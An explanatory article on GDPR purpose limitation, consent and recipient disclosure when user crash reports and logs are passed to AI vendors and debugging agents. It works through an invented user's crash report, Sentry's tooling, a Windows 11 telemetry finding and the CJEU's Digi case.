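# Purpose limitation when user diagnostics are forwarded to AI vendors and agents

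## What is in a diagnostic report, and where does it go when a developer uses AI?

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. An organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. The rule is part of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.

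A diagnostic report is whatever a user or a program sends a software developer about a fault, such as a crash report, a log file or a screenshot. People send these reports to get the fault fixed. Developers now often pass them to an AI vendor, the company that runs the model the developer sends data to. Some pass them to an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses which tools to call and what data to read or send. Whether this exceeds what the user agreed to is partly a legal question, but answering it first requires knowing what the report contains and who ends up with a copy.

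Developers have a good reason to give diagnostic reports to AI. *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a user study in which each participant debugged from four crash reports, two written by developers and two that a language model had enriched. Participants rated the enriched reports significantly more helpful without knowing which ones they were.

### Ana's crash report

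Take an invented case. Ana keeps her notes in a desktop app. One evening the app crashes, and a box appears with the question "Send a report to help us fix this problem?" She clicks Send. Her report holds:

- a stack trace, which is the list of functions that the program was in the middle of running when it failed
- the model of her laptop
- her e-mail address
- her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection
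- a file path with her name in it, `C:\Users\Ana\Notes\november.db`
- the last 200 lines of the app's log, two of which quote a note about a medical appointment of her friend Ben

Ben has never used the app. He is a bystander, meaning a person whose data is in a diagnostic report they did not send.

Sentry sells error tracking, and developers build its code library into their apps so that reports arrive on Sentry's servers already sorted. Almost every item in Ana's report appears in Sentry's *Data Collected for Electron*, documentation updated on December 3, 2026, that covers desktop apps built with web technology. The library sends the IP address by default. It does not look up the user's e-mail address, but it always sends one if the developer's code attaches it. It also sends messages that the app writes to its console as "breadcrumbs", a trail of what happened before the crash. Sentry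 warns that these may contain personal data and that file paths may contain the username. Only the laptop model needs an extra setting.

### How personal data gets in

The stack trace is usually the least personal part of a diagnostic report because it describes code. But a developer can add the values that the functions in the trace were handling, which in a note-taking app may include the user's note.

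Logs are worse, because a log line contains whatever a programmer decided to print. Chen, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Private Information Logged?*, installed 83 popular Android apps on a test device with a known name, e-mail address and set of device identifiers. They ran a tool that taps and swipes at random, then searched the resulting 667,702 log lines for exact matches with those details. They found 610 leaks, 21 of them from third-party libraries, and concluded that most occurred because developers didn't know about them. That is roughly one leak per 1,100 lines, so two sensitive lines in Ana's 200 is unusually many. But exact matching can only find the details the researchers planted. It would have missed a note about Ben, and random tapping would be unlikely to produce such a note anyway.

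A memory dump copies some or all of what a program had in working memory when it crashed, and nobody chooses its contents item by item. Microsoft acknowledges in *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows* that the memory state it may collect after a crash "may unintentionally include parts of a file you were using". When compiled code crashes, Sentry's library by default sends a minidump, a smaller kind of memory dump, which Sentry discards after processing unless the customer chooses to keep it.

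Session recordings replay what happened on the screen. Sentry's version masks all text, images and typed input unless the developer allows them through, but still captures console messages and the addresses of outgoing web requests. A screenshot is unmasked and shows whatever was open, including other people's messages. A support bundle is an archive that a user or administrator sends to a help desk. It typically contains logs and configuration files from a whole installation, so a company's bundle can carry data about its staff and customers.

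Diagnostic reports can also contain access tokens, which let whoever holds them act as the user. Sentry's library replaces the value of any field whose name contains a term like "token" or "password" with "[Filtered]". Because the filter checks field names, it misses a password typed into the middle of a sentence. Older systems did a poor job of removing sensitive data. *Crashing Privacy* (Satvat, 2018) reports finding more than 20,000 session and token identifiers, 600 passwords and 9,000 e-mail addresses in six years of leaked crash reports from a web browser.

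Filters for secrets have since become standard, but defaults are moving toward collecting more personal data. Sentry's *From one switch to a control panel* explains how the defaults changed between versions 10 and 11 of its JavaScript libraries. By default, version 10 sent no cookies, no automatically gathered user information and only the size of web requests. Version 11 sends cookies, user information and the contents of requests, along with what users type into any AI feature of the app and what it answers. Sentry argues that knowing who the user was often makes a baffling error obvious. It discloses the change and tells developers to read the table of defaults before they upgrade. Ana has no such table, and the question in her dialog box would read the same before and after the upgrade. BugSnag's *Automatically captured data* lists the user's IP address and the full web address, including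 query parameters, among the data that this competing tool collects by default.

### The Windows 11 finding

Some diagnostic data has no connection with a fault. In November 2026, the security researcher Xusheng Li took apart a Windows 11 component called `MissionControlAggregator.dll` and found a list of program names. *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools* (Li, 2026) describes how the component compares the programs a person runs with this list, which includes common developer tools and coding agents such as `claude.exe`, `codex.exe` and `cursor.exe`. A match sets a single yes-or-no flag. Li copied an ordinary Windows program and renamed it `codex.exe`, and the name alone was enough to produce a match. The report contained no prompts or source code, and the component appears to discard how long each program ran.

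Li saw the check active on one virtual machine, where he had not switched it on himself, but found it off by default in the public installation image, so he does not claim that every Windows computer does this. He concludes that the data goes to Microsoft unless the user has opted out of "optional" diagnostic data. *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026), by the anoni.net community, notes that his evidence stops at the upload queue and does not include an actual transmission. Cornelißen (2026), in *Windows 11 meldet Starts von Coding-Agenten*, found no statement from Microsoft and no independent confirmation as of November 17.

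Microsoft has not said what the marks are for. It explains in general terms that information about app activity helps it decide which apps to test and improve, but not whether these records serve that purpose. Without a stated purpose, nobody outside the company can tell whether a later use is compatible with the original purpose.

### Three routes to an AI

Suppose the developer of Ana's app uses Sentry, and an engineer there wants an AI to look at her crash.

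The simplest route is to copy the report and paste it into a chat assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. One person can decide to do this in a few seconds, possibly from a private account that the employer doesn't know about. The AI vendor then holds the report, as the developer and Sentry already do. The vendor's own suppliers may also handle it. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a third-party copy of the list published by Anthropic, which makes Claude, names Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as infrastructure for all of Anthropic's products as of June 10, 2026. Any one message need not pass through all four.

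The assistant can also pass parts of a conversation to other services. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that chat providers often warn in their policies that they may send a query to a web search service, a plugin or another outside application to answer it. If the assistant searches the web for Ana's error message, and the message contains a file path with her name in it, the search company gets her name. The vendor may also train on what people paste, depending on the product and its settings. Of the policies that *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed, only Microsoft's mentioned removing details such as names and e-mail addresses from chat inputs before training.

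On the second route, the AI is part of the error tracker, so nobody has to paste anything. Sentry's *Seer* is a debugging agent that can read error messages, stack traces, logs and the developer's source code. According to Sentry's *Autofix*, a developer can set it to start automatically once an error has occurred at least ten times, if the error is recent and a model rates it as fixable. If Ana's crash is the tenth and meets the other conditions, the AI reads the file after she clicks Send, with no further human action.

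Fewer companies may see the report this way than on the first route. Sentry states in its *AI Privacy Principles* that by default it runs other companies' models inside its own infrastructure, where the makers of those models cannot reach the data. The recipients would then be Sentry and the firms that host its service, which Sentry's *Subprocessors* lists as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. The list also includes some e-mail and customer support companies, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, both for "AI/ML services". This is compatible with the default, since Sentry allows for features that use models hosted elsewhere and promises to identify the companies involved. But the list does not show which features use which companies, so a developer has to ask whether Anthropic receives Ana's log lines. Other monitoring companies have similar arrangements. For example, Grafana Labs'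 *List of Subprocessors* includes Anthropic and the search company Tavily, both marked as optional and for AI features.

The third route connects a coding agent to both the error reports and the code, so that it can find the cause and write the fix. One way to do this is the integration described in Sentry's *Claude Agent*, which sends Seer's analysis and the "issue context" to an agent in the developer's own Anthropic account. Anthropic then receives the material under its contract with the developer, regardless of any separate agreement between Sentry and Anthropic. Sentry's *Cursor Agent* and *GitHub Copilot Agent* describe the same hand-over to Cursor and GitHub. GitHub is likely to receive something even when the developer uses another agent, because the agent puts its fix there. If the agent writes a test that reproduces Ana's crash, the test may well include her file path, which then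 stays in the code's history.

The other way is for the agent to fetch reports itself. Sentry runs a server for this, based on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI tools to outside data. Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and many others can log in to it with the engineer's permission. One of Sentry's suggested prompts is "Find all unresolved crashes in my React Native app". That request concerns everyone whose app has crashed, whereas pasting involved one report that an engineer had at least opened. The vendor of the engineer's tool receives whatever the agent retrieves. Agents can also pull in data from other services. Seer, for example, can connect to Datadog, Google Cloud, Grafana, Linear and Supabase, so a single investigation can combine their data with Ana's report.

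### Who is who under the GDPR

The GDPR classifies these companies by who makes the decisions. A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For Ana's report, the controller is the app's developer, which decided to collect reports and what to include in them. A processor handles personal data for a controller, on the controller's instructions. A subprocessor is a company that a processor engages to do part of that work. BugSplat's *GDPR & UK GDPR Compliance* shows the usual arrangement for a crash-reporting service, describing BugSplat as the processor and its customers as controllers of their users' data.

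The same company can have different roles for different data. Sentry is a processor for the developer of Ana's app, but a subprocessor for the personal data of Sourcegraph's business customers. Sourcegraph, which sells code search to businesses, lists Sentry as a subprocessor for error data that "can include email addresses and other personal data", and lists Google and OpenAI for its AI tools. Someone tracing that personal data through Sentry would have to read Sourcegraph's list, then Sentry's, then Anthropic's. An AI vendor's role is harder to determine, because a company that starts deciding for itself what to do with the data becomes a controller, even if its contract uses the word "processor".

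Article 6 of the GDPR requires a controller to have one of six legal bases for everything it does with personal data. The two that matter most for diagnostic reports are consent, which must meet strict conditions to be valid, and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests covers a use that serves an interest of the controller or someone else, such as keeping software working, as long as the interests of the people whose data is used do not outweigh it.

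The purpose is a separate requirement from the legal basis, though people often confuse them. A legal basis permits the use, while the purpose is what the data is for, and the controller has to specify it when collecting the data. Ana's developer gave the purpose as "to help us fix this problem". The scope of that purpose depends largely on the words "us" and "this".

### Four uses of one report

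Once the report has reached an AI by any of the three routes, the developer or the vendor can do quite different things with it. Four of them, still in the invented case, are:

- **Use A:** finding the cause of one crash. The AI reads Ana's report and explains why the app failed for her.
- **Use B:** sorting all reports by cause. The AI compares Ana's report with everyone else's and groups the ones that look like the same fault, so that engineers can start with the commonest.
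- **Use C:** keeping reports as test cases for the developer's own AI tool. The developer is building a debugging assistant, and runs each new version on old reports with known causes. It keeps Ana's long after her crash is fixed.
- **Use D:** the vendor training a general model. Ana's report becomes part of the material from which the vendor builds a model that it sells to anyone, for any task.

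Autofix performs Use A. Use B is already routine and hard to avoid. Sentry tells customers that it uses Seer to group errors and that no setting turns this off, so a developer who objects has to write their own grouping rules.

For C and D, the terms vary by company, and Sentry's are fairly restrictive. Sentry's *Service Data Usage* rules out using customers' data to train third parties' models. Sentry may train its own models on identifiable data, but only with authorisation, and it promises to remove personal details first. Sentry's customer, the app's developer, gives this authorisation in the account settings and can do so without Ana knowing.

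## What has a user agreed to by sending a report?

Ana clicked Send on a box that asked "Send a report to help us fix this problem?" Most people would call that consent. In this setting, though, the word can mean three things:

- a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR
- permission to read data from her laptop, which a separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires in Article 5(3)
- an ordinary expectation about who will see the report and what they will do with it

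A developer may have a good legal basis for using Ana's report and still surprise her by sending it to an AI vendor. Even if Ana regards her click as permission, it may not count as consent under the GDPR.

### Consent may not be the legal basis

Many developers rely on a legal basis other than consent. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, has published an analysis of the legal bases for app analytics, including crash analysis and debugging. It argues that keeping an app secure and available is part of providing it. On that view, a developer could rely on Article 6(1)(b), which permits processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the user.

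The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree on common positions, considers that improving an app usually isn't objectively necessary for the contract with the user. It rejected WhatsApp Ireland's attempt to rely on contract for that purpose. The IAPP considers legitimate interests or consent more appropriate for improvement. On this reading, Use A (finding the cause of Ana's crash) is debugging, while Use C (keeping her report to test the developer's own AI tool) looks much more like improvement.

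The IAPP also argues that consent isn't available for debugging, because users generally couldn't withdraw it and keep using the service. That is true of an app that logs every crash regardless of what the user wants, but Ana can presumably decline to send a report and keep taking notes. Her ability to decline also weakens the argument from contract, because it's hard to call a report necessary if the app works for people who never send one. A developer in this position who doesn't want to rely on consent is probably safer with legitimate interests.

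The choice of legal basis affects what Ana can do later. If she consented, she can withdraw her consent at any time without giving a reason, and the developer must then erase the data unless another legal basis covers it. If the developer relies on legitimate interests, she can object for reasons specific to her situation, but the developer may continue if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests. If the developer relies on contract, she has no right to withdraw or object in these ways.

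The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) call it fundamentally unfair to tell people that their consent is the legal basis while actually relying on another one. A developer can offer a choice without relying on consent, and the guidelines mention legitimate interests combined with an opt-out. But a box with a Send button looks very much like a request for consent, so a developer relying on another basis should explain that in the privacy notice.

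The rest of the GDPR still applies after a user gives valid consent. In an opinion on large platforms that ask users to accept behavioural advertising or pay, the EDPB (2024) reminded the platforms that this includes purpose limitation. In earlier guidelines, it said that consent does not legitimise collecting data that the stated purpose doesn't need. If the two log lines about Ben don't help find the fault, Ana's click doesn't justify collecting them.

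### Ana's prompt against the conditions

If the developer relies on consent, the GDPR's definition applies. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", where the data subject is the person the data is about. Article 7 adds rules on proof and withdrawal. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary for organisations, treats consent as invalid if any of the four elements in the definition is missing.

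Ana's choice looks free as long as the box also has a button for declining and the app restarts normally when she presses it. The EDPB contrasts this kind of case with a photo-editing app that people can't use unless they accept location tracking and behavioural advertising, neither of which photo editing requires. Ana would have less choice at work. The EDPB thinks employees are unlikely to feel able to refuse their employer, so a company that wants crash reports from its staff's laptops should usually find another legal basis.

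The prompt's "fix this problem" is also fairly specific, and much narrower than "improving user experience", which the EDPB rejects as too vague. But a narrow purpose permits fewer uses. Recital 32, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, allows a single consent to cover everything a controller does for the same purpose, but calls for consent to each purpose if there are several. Use A fits the prompt's wording. Use B (sorting all reports by cause) is arguable, because grouping Ana's crash with similar ones may help to fix it but also helps engineers decide which other problems to fix first. A user who reads "this problem" has no reason to think of Use C, or of Use D, in which the vendor trains a general model.

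The prompt doesn't give Ana enough information. Under Recital 42, she should know at least who the controller is and what the purposes are. "Us" presumably means the developer, whose name Ana may not know. The EDPB also expects a description of the type of data and the right to withdraw consent, and Article 7(3) requires the controller to mention withdrawal before the person consents. Ana can't tell from "a report" that she is sending a file path with her name in it, let alone two lines from a note about a friend's medical appointment, and the box doesn't mention withdrawal.

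Developers understandably keep such boxes short. Under Recital 32, an electronic request should be concise and not disrupt the service unnecessarily, and someone whose app has just crashed is unlikely to read a page of text. But a link to a preview of the report takes little space.

Clicking Send is a clear affirmative action, so the prompt meets that requirement. It would not if the prompt also contained a pre-ticked option to "always send reports" and Ana left it ticked, because the GDPR doesn't accept pre-ticked boxes or silence as consent.

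Withdrawing consent is harder in practice than in law. The law requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting, and the EDPB takes this quite literally, so a person who consented with one click should be able to withdraw with similar ease. But most crash dialogs disappear after the click. Even if Ana finds an address to write to, the developer has to find every copy of her report, including any that an engineer pasted into a chat assistant from a private account.

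The developer must also be able to prove that Ana consented. A record of her click and the wording is a start. But an update like Sentry's can change what a report contains, so the developer also needs to know what Ana's report contained when she sent it.

Consent to use health data must meet a higher standard: it has to be explicit. If the log had quoted a note about Ana's own appointment, and the developer relied on her consent to use it, she would have had to make what the EDPB calls an express statement. She could do that by filling in a form or pressing a button that clearly confirms her consent. Saying yes to a general question about fixing a problem wouldn't be enough. Since the appointment is Ben's, Ana can't give that consent for him.

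So the prompt as worded isn't valid consent even for Use A. The developer could probably fix this by naming itself, offering a preview and explaining how to withdraw. Those changes wouldn't extend Ana's consent to Use C or D, because they wouldn't change the purpose.

### Permission to read the laptop

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known as the cookie rule, applies whenever someone stores information on a user's device or gains access to information already there, whether or not that information is personal data. It therefore covers the laptop model and the stack trace even if they identify nobody.

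By default, a developer needs Ana's consent to read the report off her laptop, and the EDPB confirms that this consent must meet the GDPR's conditions. The developer may need that consent even if it relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for handling the report.

There are two exceptions. The first covers access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication. The second, which matters more here, covers access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, explained in its *Opinion 04/2012 on Cookie Consent Exemption* that necessity depends on the user's point of view, not the provider's.

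A developer could argue that Ana requested this by clicking Send, since the app can't send a crash report without reading it first. The argument is reasonable for the stack trace. It is weaker for 200 lines of log that she didn't know about, and weaker still for an app that uploads reports without asking, because its user has requested only a place to keep notes. The Windows 11 component that checks for coding agents would raise the same difficulty if its records leave the computer. Even a yes-or-no flag could be covered, because Article 5(3) has no exception for small amounts of information.

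Article 5(3) covers getting the data off the device. Once the report is on the developer's server, forwarding it to an AI vendor doesn't involve Ana's laptop, so whether the developer may do so is again a question under the GDPR. If an agent then has the app fetch more of the log from her laptop, Article 5(3) applies again.

### The duty to disclose recipients

Whatever legal basis the developer relies on, it has to tell Ana who gets her data. Article 13(1)(e) of the GDPR requires a controller that collects personal data from someone to tell them, at that time, "the recipients or categories of recipients". The GDPR defines a recipient as anyone to whom the data are disclosed, "whether a third party or not", so an AI vendor counts even if it works only on the developer's instructions.

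The wording seems to let the developer choose between naming recipients and giving only categories. In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered similar words in a case about the right of access, which lets people ask what an organisation holds about them. In January 2019, an Austrian man asked the country's main postal company who had received his data. The company replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing and referred him to a website. During the litigation it listed types of recipient, including mail-order advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties, but it still gave no names.

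Two Austrian courts found it sufficient to name only the categories, because Article 15(1)(c) refers to "recipients or categories of recipient". The Austrian Supreme Court had doubts, reasoning that if controllers could choose, almost none would name the recipients. The CJEU sided with the man. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-154/21* (2023), people have a right to know the actual recipients unless the controller cannot identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

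The case concerned requests under Article 15, so under Article 13 a developer's privacy notice may still describe recipients by category, such as "companies that provide AI debugging tools". "Service providers" would be a poor description because Ana would learn almost nothing from it, and under the Article 29 Working Party's transparency guidelines, categories should be as specific as possible. But if Ana asks who received her report, the developer generally has to answer with names, which it can only do if it keeps track of which AI vendor received which reports.

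The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, applies the duty to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It concludes that an organisation must disclose the identity of any additional recipients that an agent brings in, such as when the agent sends personal data to another entity's generative AI service. Both the agent's users and the people whose data it handles must then receive adequate information. For the note-taking app, these are the engineer who runs the agent and Ana. The AEPD also wants organisations to tell people if the agent changes how long their data is kept. The law firm Linklaters reads the guidance the same way in *Agentic AI and data protection* and expects many controllers to have to update their privacy notices.

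The AEPD adds that if using an agent involves a new purpose, the organisation must tell people about that purpose beforehand. The English text cites Article 13(2) for this duty, but it is in Article 13(3). Article 13(2) lists further details, such as storage periods and the right to complain, that the organisation must supply with the new purpose where relevant.

### Why a new vendor can need notice but not consent

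Suppose the developer of Ana's app switches from one AI vendor to another to find the causes of crashes. Both vendors use the reports only as the developer instructs. The purpose hasn't changed, so if Ana's original consent was valid, it still covers the work. The EDPB doesn't require a consent request to name processors, but it does require the controller to include them among the recipients or categories of recipients it discloses under Articles 13 and 14. The request does have to name any other controller that wants to rely on Ana's consent. A vendor that trained a general model for its own ends would probably be such a controller.

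The AEPD separates notice from legal basis in much the same way. An organisation that adds an agent without adding processing of personal data needs no new legal basis. Its example is an employee who arranges business travel. If an agent inside the organisation takes over the job and queries the same services, the processing is the same. A close parallel would be an agent that runs on the developer's own computers and reads the crash reports an engineer used to read. Sending the reports to an outside company is less clearly parallel, because that company then holds a new copy.

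The duty to inform is weak on timing. Article 13(1) applies when the developer collects the data, and Article 13(3) applies when the purpose changes. Neither expressly covers a report that Ana sends in March and the developer passes to a new vendor in June for the same purpose. The developer still has to be transparent under Article 5, and the AEPD holds that people must know about additional recipients. But the GDPR doesn't specify whether the developer must e-mail Ana or can just update its privacy notice, which wouldn't help her much because she has no reason to reread it.

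Ana's other rights depend on this information. If she has the developer erase her report, Article 19 requires the developer to inform each recipient, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The developer must also tell her who the recipients are if she asks. But if she doesn't know that an AI vendor received her report, she is unlikely to ask whether the vendor has deleted it.

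### What users expect

A developer can comply with all of this and still do something that users would object to. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers an explanation in her theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that privacy is a matter of information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than of secrecy or control. A patient expects a doctor to show test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

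The theory describes a flow of information by five things: who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the conditions under which it is shared, such as confidentiality or a promise to use it only for treatment. Nissenbaum calls these conditions transmission principles. Changing any of the five can breach a norm.

Ana probably thinks she is sending technical information to the people who make her app, on condition that they use it for repairs. When an engineer pastes the report into a chat assistant, the purpose stays the same but the recipient changes. If the vendor may keep the report for its own use, the conditions change too. Purpose limitation alone would catch only some of these changes, because it concerns what the data is for. Under contextual integrity, the new recipient is a reason for suspicion even in Use A.

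Nissenbaum still allows a suspect practice to override an existing norm if it serves the values of the setting better. A developer could argue that people who report crashes want them fixed, and that using an AI to fix them sooner serves that aim. That is a decent argument for Use A, particularly if the vendor deletes the report afterwards. It gives little support to Use D, where the benefit to Ana is remote and the vendor keeps whatever the model has learned.

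The larger difficulty is finding out what the norms are. Most people have never thought about where a crash report goes, and those who have may already assume that a developer uses outside suppliers. The closest survey evidence is *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), in which Noah Apthorpe and colleagues asked 1,731 American adults to rate the acceptability of 3,840 information flows from household devices, varying the recipient and the conditions. Consent made flows more acceptable, while advertising use and indefinite storage made them less acceptable. This supports the idea that people care about the terms of a transfer as well as the data. But the respondents rated flows from devices such as door locks and sleep monitors rather than crash reports, and most of them had not yet used a language model, so the survey can't show whether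 Ana would mind an AI vendor reading her stack trace.

Users' expectations also have some legal weight. Reasonable expectations count in the GDPR's balancing test for legitimate interests (Recital 47) and in its compatibility test for new purposes. A developer who doesn't mention AI therefore weakens its legal position, because users have no reason to expect AI to process their reports.

### The Kimi Work claim

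The gap between what people think they are sending and what they send may be larger when the faulty product is an AI. According to an unconfirmed claim from August 2026, Kimi Work, a product of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attached a user's five most recent sessions to each feedback report. A session is the record of one piece of work with the AI and can include whatever the user typed or uploaded.

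Moonshot AI's *How do I contact Kimi Support?* says that feedback sent from inside Kimi automatically includes "your device and account information". It doesn't mention sessions or address the claim. Moonshot's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since August 4, doesn't make clear whether logs contain users' conversations. It lists conversation content among the device and log information Moonshot may collect, but elsewhere classes log data as "non-communication content data".

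If the claim is right, someone who reports a fault in one session also sends four other sessions that may have nothing to do with it. Under the GDPR, that person would not have given informed consent, because they didn't know what type of data they were sending. Moonshot would also need to explain why it needed the other four sessions to investigate the fault. There could be a technical reason, since some faults build up over several sessions, but then the feedback form could say so.

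Moonshot's policy treats starting to use its products as agreement to all of the policy's terms. The EDPB presumes that consent bundled in this way is not freely given. However, the policy refers to China's Personal Information Protection Law, and the GDPR would apply to Moonshot only to the extent that it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Moonshot says it de-identifies users' content before training on it. People who don't want their content used for training have to contact customer service and verify their identity, which is considerably more work than starting to use the app.

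Kimi Code, a separate Moonshot product for programmers, has a more open feedback process. According to Moonshot AI's *Contact and Feedback*, users can send text only, text with the current session's logs, or text with the logs and their codebase. Moonshot promises to use attachments only for diagnosis and never to share them, which seems to rule out forwarding them to another company's AI.

According to Moonshot AI's *Changelog* (2026), version 2.6.2, released on November 14, removed the text-only option and began showing users the current session's files before they confirm. Users now have a better idea of what they are sending, but someone who only wants to report a spelling mistake in a menu has to attach the session's logs or use another channel, such as e-mail or GitHub.

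## Is having an AI look for the fault a new purpose?

Ana sent her report "to help us fix this problem". If an engineer had read it and found the bug, the developer would have used her data for that purpose. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, the purpose limitation rule, determines whether that changes when an AI reads the report.

The article requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it afterwards in a way that is "incompatible with those purposes". So the GDPR doesn't forbid every new purpose. The controller has to compare a new purpose with the old one using the five factors in Article 6(4), known as the compatibility test. If the new purpose fails the test, the controller needs the person's consent to it or a law that permits it.

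Having an AI look for the cause of one crash (Use A) is fairly clearly not a new purpose, because it serves the purpose the developer gave Ana. The other three uses are harder to judge, as is what else happens to the report in the process.

### Why "improving our products" may be too vague

A privacy notice may state a much broader purpose than a crash dialog does, such as "improving our products", and a developer might hope that this covers any use of a report.

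In its 2013 guidance on purpose limitation, issued under the directive that the GDPR later replaced, the Article 29 Working Party said a purpose must be detailed enough to show which uses it includes and which it doesn't. It gave "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as examples that are usually not specific enough without more detail.

"Improving our products" has the same defect. Finding the cause of Ana's crash improves the product, but so do sorting everyone's reports (Use B) and keeping them to test the developer's AI tool (Use C). Even Use D, in which the vendor trains a general model, arguably improves the product eventually if the developer builds features on the vendor's model. Because the stated purpose doesn't rule out any use, Ana can't predict from it how her report will be used, and an authority can't compare a later use against it.

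The description can be short. "To find and fix the causes of crashes in this app" is specific enough, and the Working Party warned that detailed, legalistic statements can end up as disclaimers. The developer can still use "improving our products" as a heading if it lists the separate purposes underneath.

Naming the technology does little to specify the purpose either. "We use your data to train AI" describes a method but leaves out what the AI is for. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, doubt that "machine learning" or "model training" is specific enough to count as a purpose, because people have to be able to foresee how an organisation will use their data.

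A developer gains no freedom by describing the purpose vaguely. According to the Working Party, the real purpose then has to be reconstructed from the facts, including what users would reasonably have understood. If a dialog box appears after a crash, its purpose is probably to help fix crashes.

### The five factors

Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
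- the context in which it collected the data, particularly its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, particularly whether it includes special categories such as health data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The list isn't exhaustive. Recital 50 adds that context includes what people can reasonably expect, given their relationship with the controller.

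The link between the purposes depends more on their substance than on their wording. The Working Party asked whether the later use was already implied in the original purpose or was a logical next step. The further apart the two purposes are, the more the other factors have to compensate for the gap.

Context can outweigh a carefully drafted policy. In one of the Working Party's examples, a photo-sharing site promises to share users' photos only with the people they choose. Two years later, it announces that anyone who doesn't remove their photos within 30 days will have licensed them to the site for any purpose. The Working Party considered this incompatible with the original purpose and doubted that making users click "I accept" would change that. A developer that adds AI training to its privacy policy and treats silence as agreement would be in much the same position.

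The more sensitive the data, the less room there is for new uses. The consequences to consider include benefits as well as harms, and the Working Party counted distress at losing control over one's information as a harm. It also treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, for example when a different controller uses the data in another setting with unknown effects. Safeguards such as technical measures, telling people about the new use and letting them refuse can make up for some weakness elsewhere in the assessment.

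Two more of the Working Party's examples are relevant to crash reports because both involve giving data to another organisation. In the first, a school gives the contact details of pupils and their parents to a non-profit that runs workshops on internet safety. The aim is close to the school's own and the children would benefit. But the school could have told the parents about the workshops itself, so the transfer was unnecessary, which suggests it was incompatible with the original purpose. In the second, a public vehicle registry gives a car manufacturer the details of owners whose cars have a dangerous fault. This is probably compatible, because the owners benefit, the registry has the most reliable addresses, and a contract forbids the manufacturer from using the data for anything else.

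A developer that sends Ana's report to an AI vendor wants its case to resemble the vehicle registry's. For that, it needs a contract that limits what the vendor does and a reason for sending the data it includes. If the stack trace is enough to find the bug, sending 200 lines of log looks more like what the school did.

Recital 50 also requires the controller to have first met all the requirements for the original processing to be lawful, a condition developers can easily miss. Passing the compatibility test doesn't make up for unlawful original processing. A developer that relies only on Ana's click, which isn't valid consent, fails this condition before the five factors are considered.

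### The Digi case

The EU's highest court has applied the test to debugging, though not to AI. In April 2018, a technical failure affected a server at Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new test database. It fixed the errors but didn't delete the copy.

In September 2019, an ethical hacker (someone who looks for security holes to report them) told Digi that he had accessed data on about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the hole, offered him a reward, signed a confidentiality agreement with him and deleted the database. It then reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection authority, the NAIH.

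In May 2020, the NAIH fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000. It found that Digi had breached purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule in Article 5(1)(e) that a controller may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. The test database had served no purpose for nearly 18 months. Digi challenged the decision, and the Budapest High Court asked the CJEU whether copying the data had changed its purpose.

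In October 2022, the CJEU held in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (C-77/21) that storing existing data in a new database is "further processing", as is anything else a controller does with data after collecting it, whatever the purpose. But compatibility becomes an issue only if the new purpose isn't identical to the old one.

Digi argued that its test database served the purpose for which it already held subscribers' data, because it kept that data accessible until the errors were corrected. The NAIH argued that testing and correcting errors was a separate purpose. The CJEU treated testing and error correction as the new purpose and compared it with the original one of concluding and performing subscription contracts.

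The Court of Justice left the final assessment to the Hungarian court but strongly indicated that Digi's tests were compatible with the original purpose. It explained that the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and keep later uses within people's legitimate expectations. Digi's tests had such a link because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers were paying for. Customers could expect a company to fix such errors. Nothing in the file suggested that the data was sensitive, that the tests harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, although the Hungarian court had to check this.

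Digi lost on the separate question of storage. A controller may not keep personal data in a test database for longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi said it had failed to delete the data through an oversight, but the judges considered that irrelevant.

The case then went back to Budapest. According to *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, by the lawyer Bálint Halász, the Hungarian court held in March 2023 that the test database was compatible with the original purpose but that Digi had kept it unreasonably long. The court annulled the finding on purpose limitation and the amount of the fine, and sent the case back to the NAIH. Hungary's supreme court declined to hear a further appeal. In June 2023, the NAIH set a new fine of 80 million forints, about €208,000, so most of the penalty remained even though the purpose had been acceptable.

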